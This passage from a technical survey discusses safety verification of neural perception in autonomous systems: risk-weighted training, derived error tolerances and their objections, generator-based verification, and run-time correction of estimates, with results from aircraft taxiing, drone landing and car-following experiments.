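*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives each error in each state a number, ρ(s, ε), whereas contracts and weakest assumptions sort outputs into acceptable and unacceptable. The number measures how bad the outcome would be after error ε in state s, if later errors follow an assumed pattern. A setting controls how cautious the number is, from 0, which uses the average outcome, to 1, which uses the worst.

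Their simplest example is a motor that has to keep a pendulum upright, using a network that estimates the pendulum's angle from camera images. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side. If the network outputs 0.4, the motor still pushes the pendulum back, but if it outputs 0, the motor does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Ordinary training penalises the two errors equally, although the second is riskier.

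Corso and colleagues use the risk function in two ways. They add it to the quantity that training minimises:

(ordinary loss) + λ · ρ(s, ε)

They also collect more training images in the states where errors matter most. They weight each state by the risk of the worst error minus the risk of a perfect estimate. A state where a crash is inevitable has a high risk but a low weight, because a better estimate wouldn't help.

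For the pendulum, adding the risk term raised the average time before failure from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. Another experiment tested a detector that looks for other aircraft in camera images, using 1,000 simulated encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision without avoiding action. Using both techniques reduced near mid-air collisions by 37% compared with ordinary training. On its own, choosing the images by risk reduced them by 33%.

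This method needs a fixed controller, a model of the system, a guess at the pattern of future errors and a score for how bad each outcome is. It also assumes that an error depends only on the current state, which excludes perception software that combines images over time. In the aircraft test, Corso and colleagues counted only missed aircraft as risky because they assumed that false alarms don't affect the risk of collision. That assumption may not hold in general, since unnecessary turns caused a near-collision in the ACAS Xu tail chase.

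Corso and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee safety. Someone could turn the risk function into a safe output set by accepting every error whose risk is below some maximum, but they would have to choose that maximum, which is another tolerance.

### Objections to derived tolerances

The derived set of tolerated errors is accurate only if the models of the aircraft and the controller are. Suppose a crosswind in the one-dimensional example can push the aircraft up to 1 metre sideways at each step. At x = 10, the tolerated errors then run from −8 to 28 instead of from −10 to 30. An engineer who left the wind out of the model could certify a network whose errors let the aircraft leave the pavement.

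The usual reply is to include such disturbances in the model and repeat the calculation whenever the controller changes. This is quick for the taxiing aircraft, where each of Lin and colleagues' calculations took no more than two seconds, but their model tracks only three quantities. This approach also leaves out any disturbance that nobody has thought of.

Another objection is that the guarantee holds only in the environments covered. This applies more to conformance than to the derived set. An estimate that is safe at noon is also safe at dusk if the aircraft moves in the same way, but the network may be much less likely to produce it at dusk. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results make sense only if conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples. A defender of contracts can reply that the list of covered lighting conditions is itself useful, because an airport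 could forbid automatic landings outside it, as long as somebody measures the light. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses the same gap by combining the safety proof with a check of the system in the environment where it will operate.

The third weakness is that engineers often check conformance only on samples. They can avoid this by replacing the camera with an image generator, a network that draws what the camera would see from a given position. A verification tool can then cover every image the generator can produce. According to Ladner and colleagues, the LinearizeNN benchmark joins such a generator to the taxiing controller in one network, whose inputs are the aircraft's offset and heading and two numbers that vary the image.

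In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) improved the generator by varying the picture through physical quantities, such as lighting. On taxiing images, their smallest generator had 50,000 parameters and reproduced unseen frames more accurately than an older one with 2.76 million. They also completed an emergency-braking benchmark that uses an older generator, proving 6,536 of its 10,000 groups of starting states safe and finding failures in the other 3,464. Earlier work had left 38% of the groups unresolved.

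These proofs cover every image the generator can draw, but a real camera could produce an image that the generator can't. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge this, and they trained and tested their generators only on simulated images. Engineers who use this method have to ask whether the generator is faithful instead of whether they sampled enough images.

### Correcting the estimate during use

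Engineers can also use a contract while the system is running, but they have to invert it because it starts from the true state, which is unknown at that point. An inverse perception contract starts from the network's estimate and gives a set of true values that could have produced it.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a network to produce such sets for a small drone that locates a landing pad with its camera. On test data, the sets missed the pad's true position less than 0.2% of the time. A controller that used the sets landed the drone safely, while one that used only the estimates failed. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, applied a similar idea to route planning. They estimated a limit on the error that holds with high probability near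 the training data, and planned only routes that stay in that region and remain safe despite the error.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) correct the estimate itself. For each estimate, their software finds the set of possible true states and passes the riskiest one to the controller. For example, if the car ahead could be anywhere from 22 to 35 metres away, the controller acts as if it were 22 metres away.

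The test used a simulated car that has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them when it had perfect information, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used the learned perception software. The correction made the car safe in 33 of the other 45 scenarios (73%), and made those journeys only 2.8% longer on average.

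Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to sets that didn't contain the true state. On test data, the sets contained it 91.2% of the time. The controller must also have mattered, because the same correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller but only 6 of 15 with another.

Their safety proof also requires that any action that is safe in a riskier state be safe in a less risky one. This condition suits braking, since a car that brakes in time for an obstacle 22 metres away also brakes in time for one at 35. It fits steering less well. A left turn that keeps an aircraft on the taxiway when it is at the right-hand edge would take it off the taxiway if it were at the left-hand edge, although both positions are equally risky. Picking the riskiest state therefore helps with steering only if the set of possible positions is narrow enough to show which way to turn.
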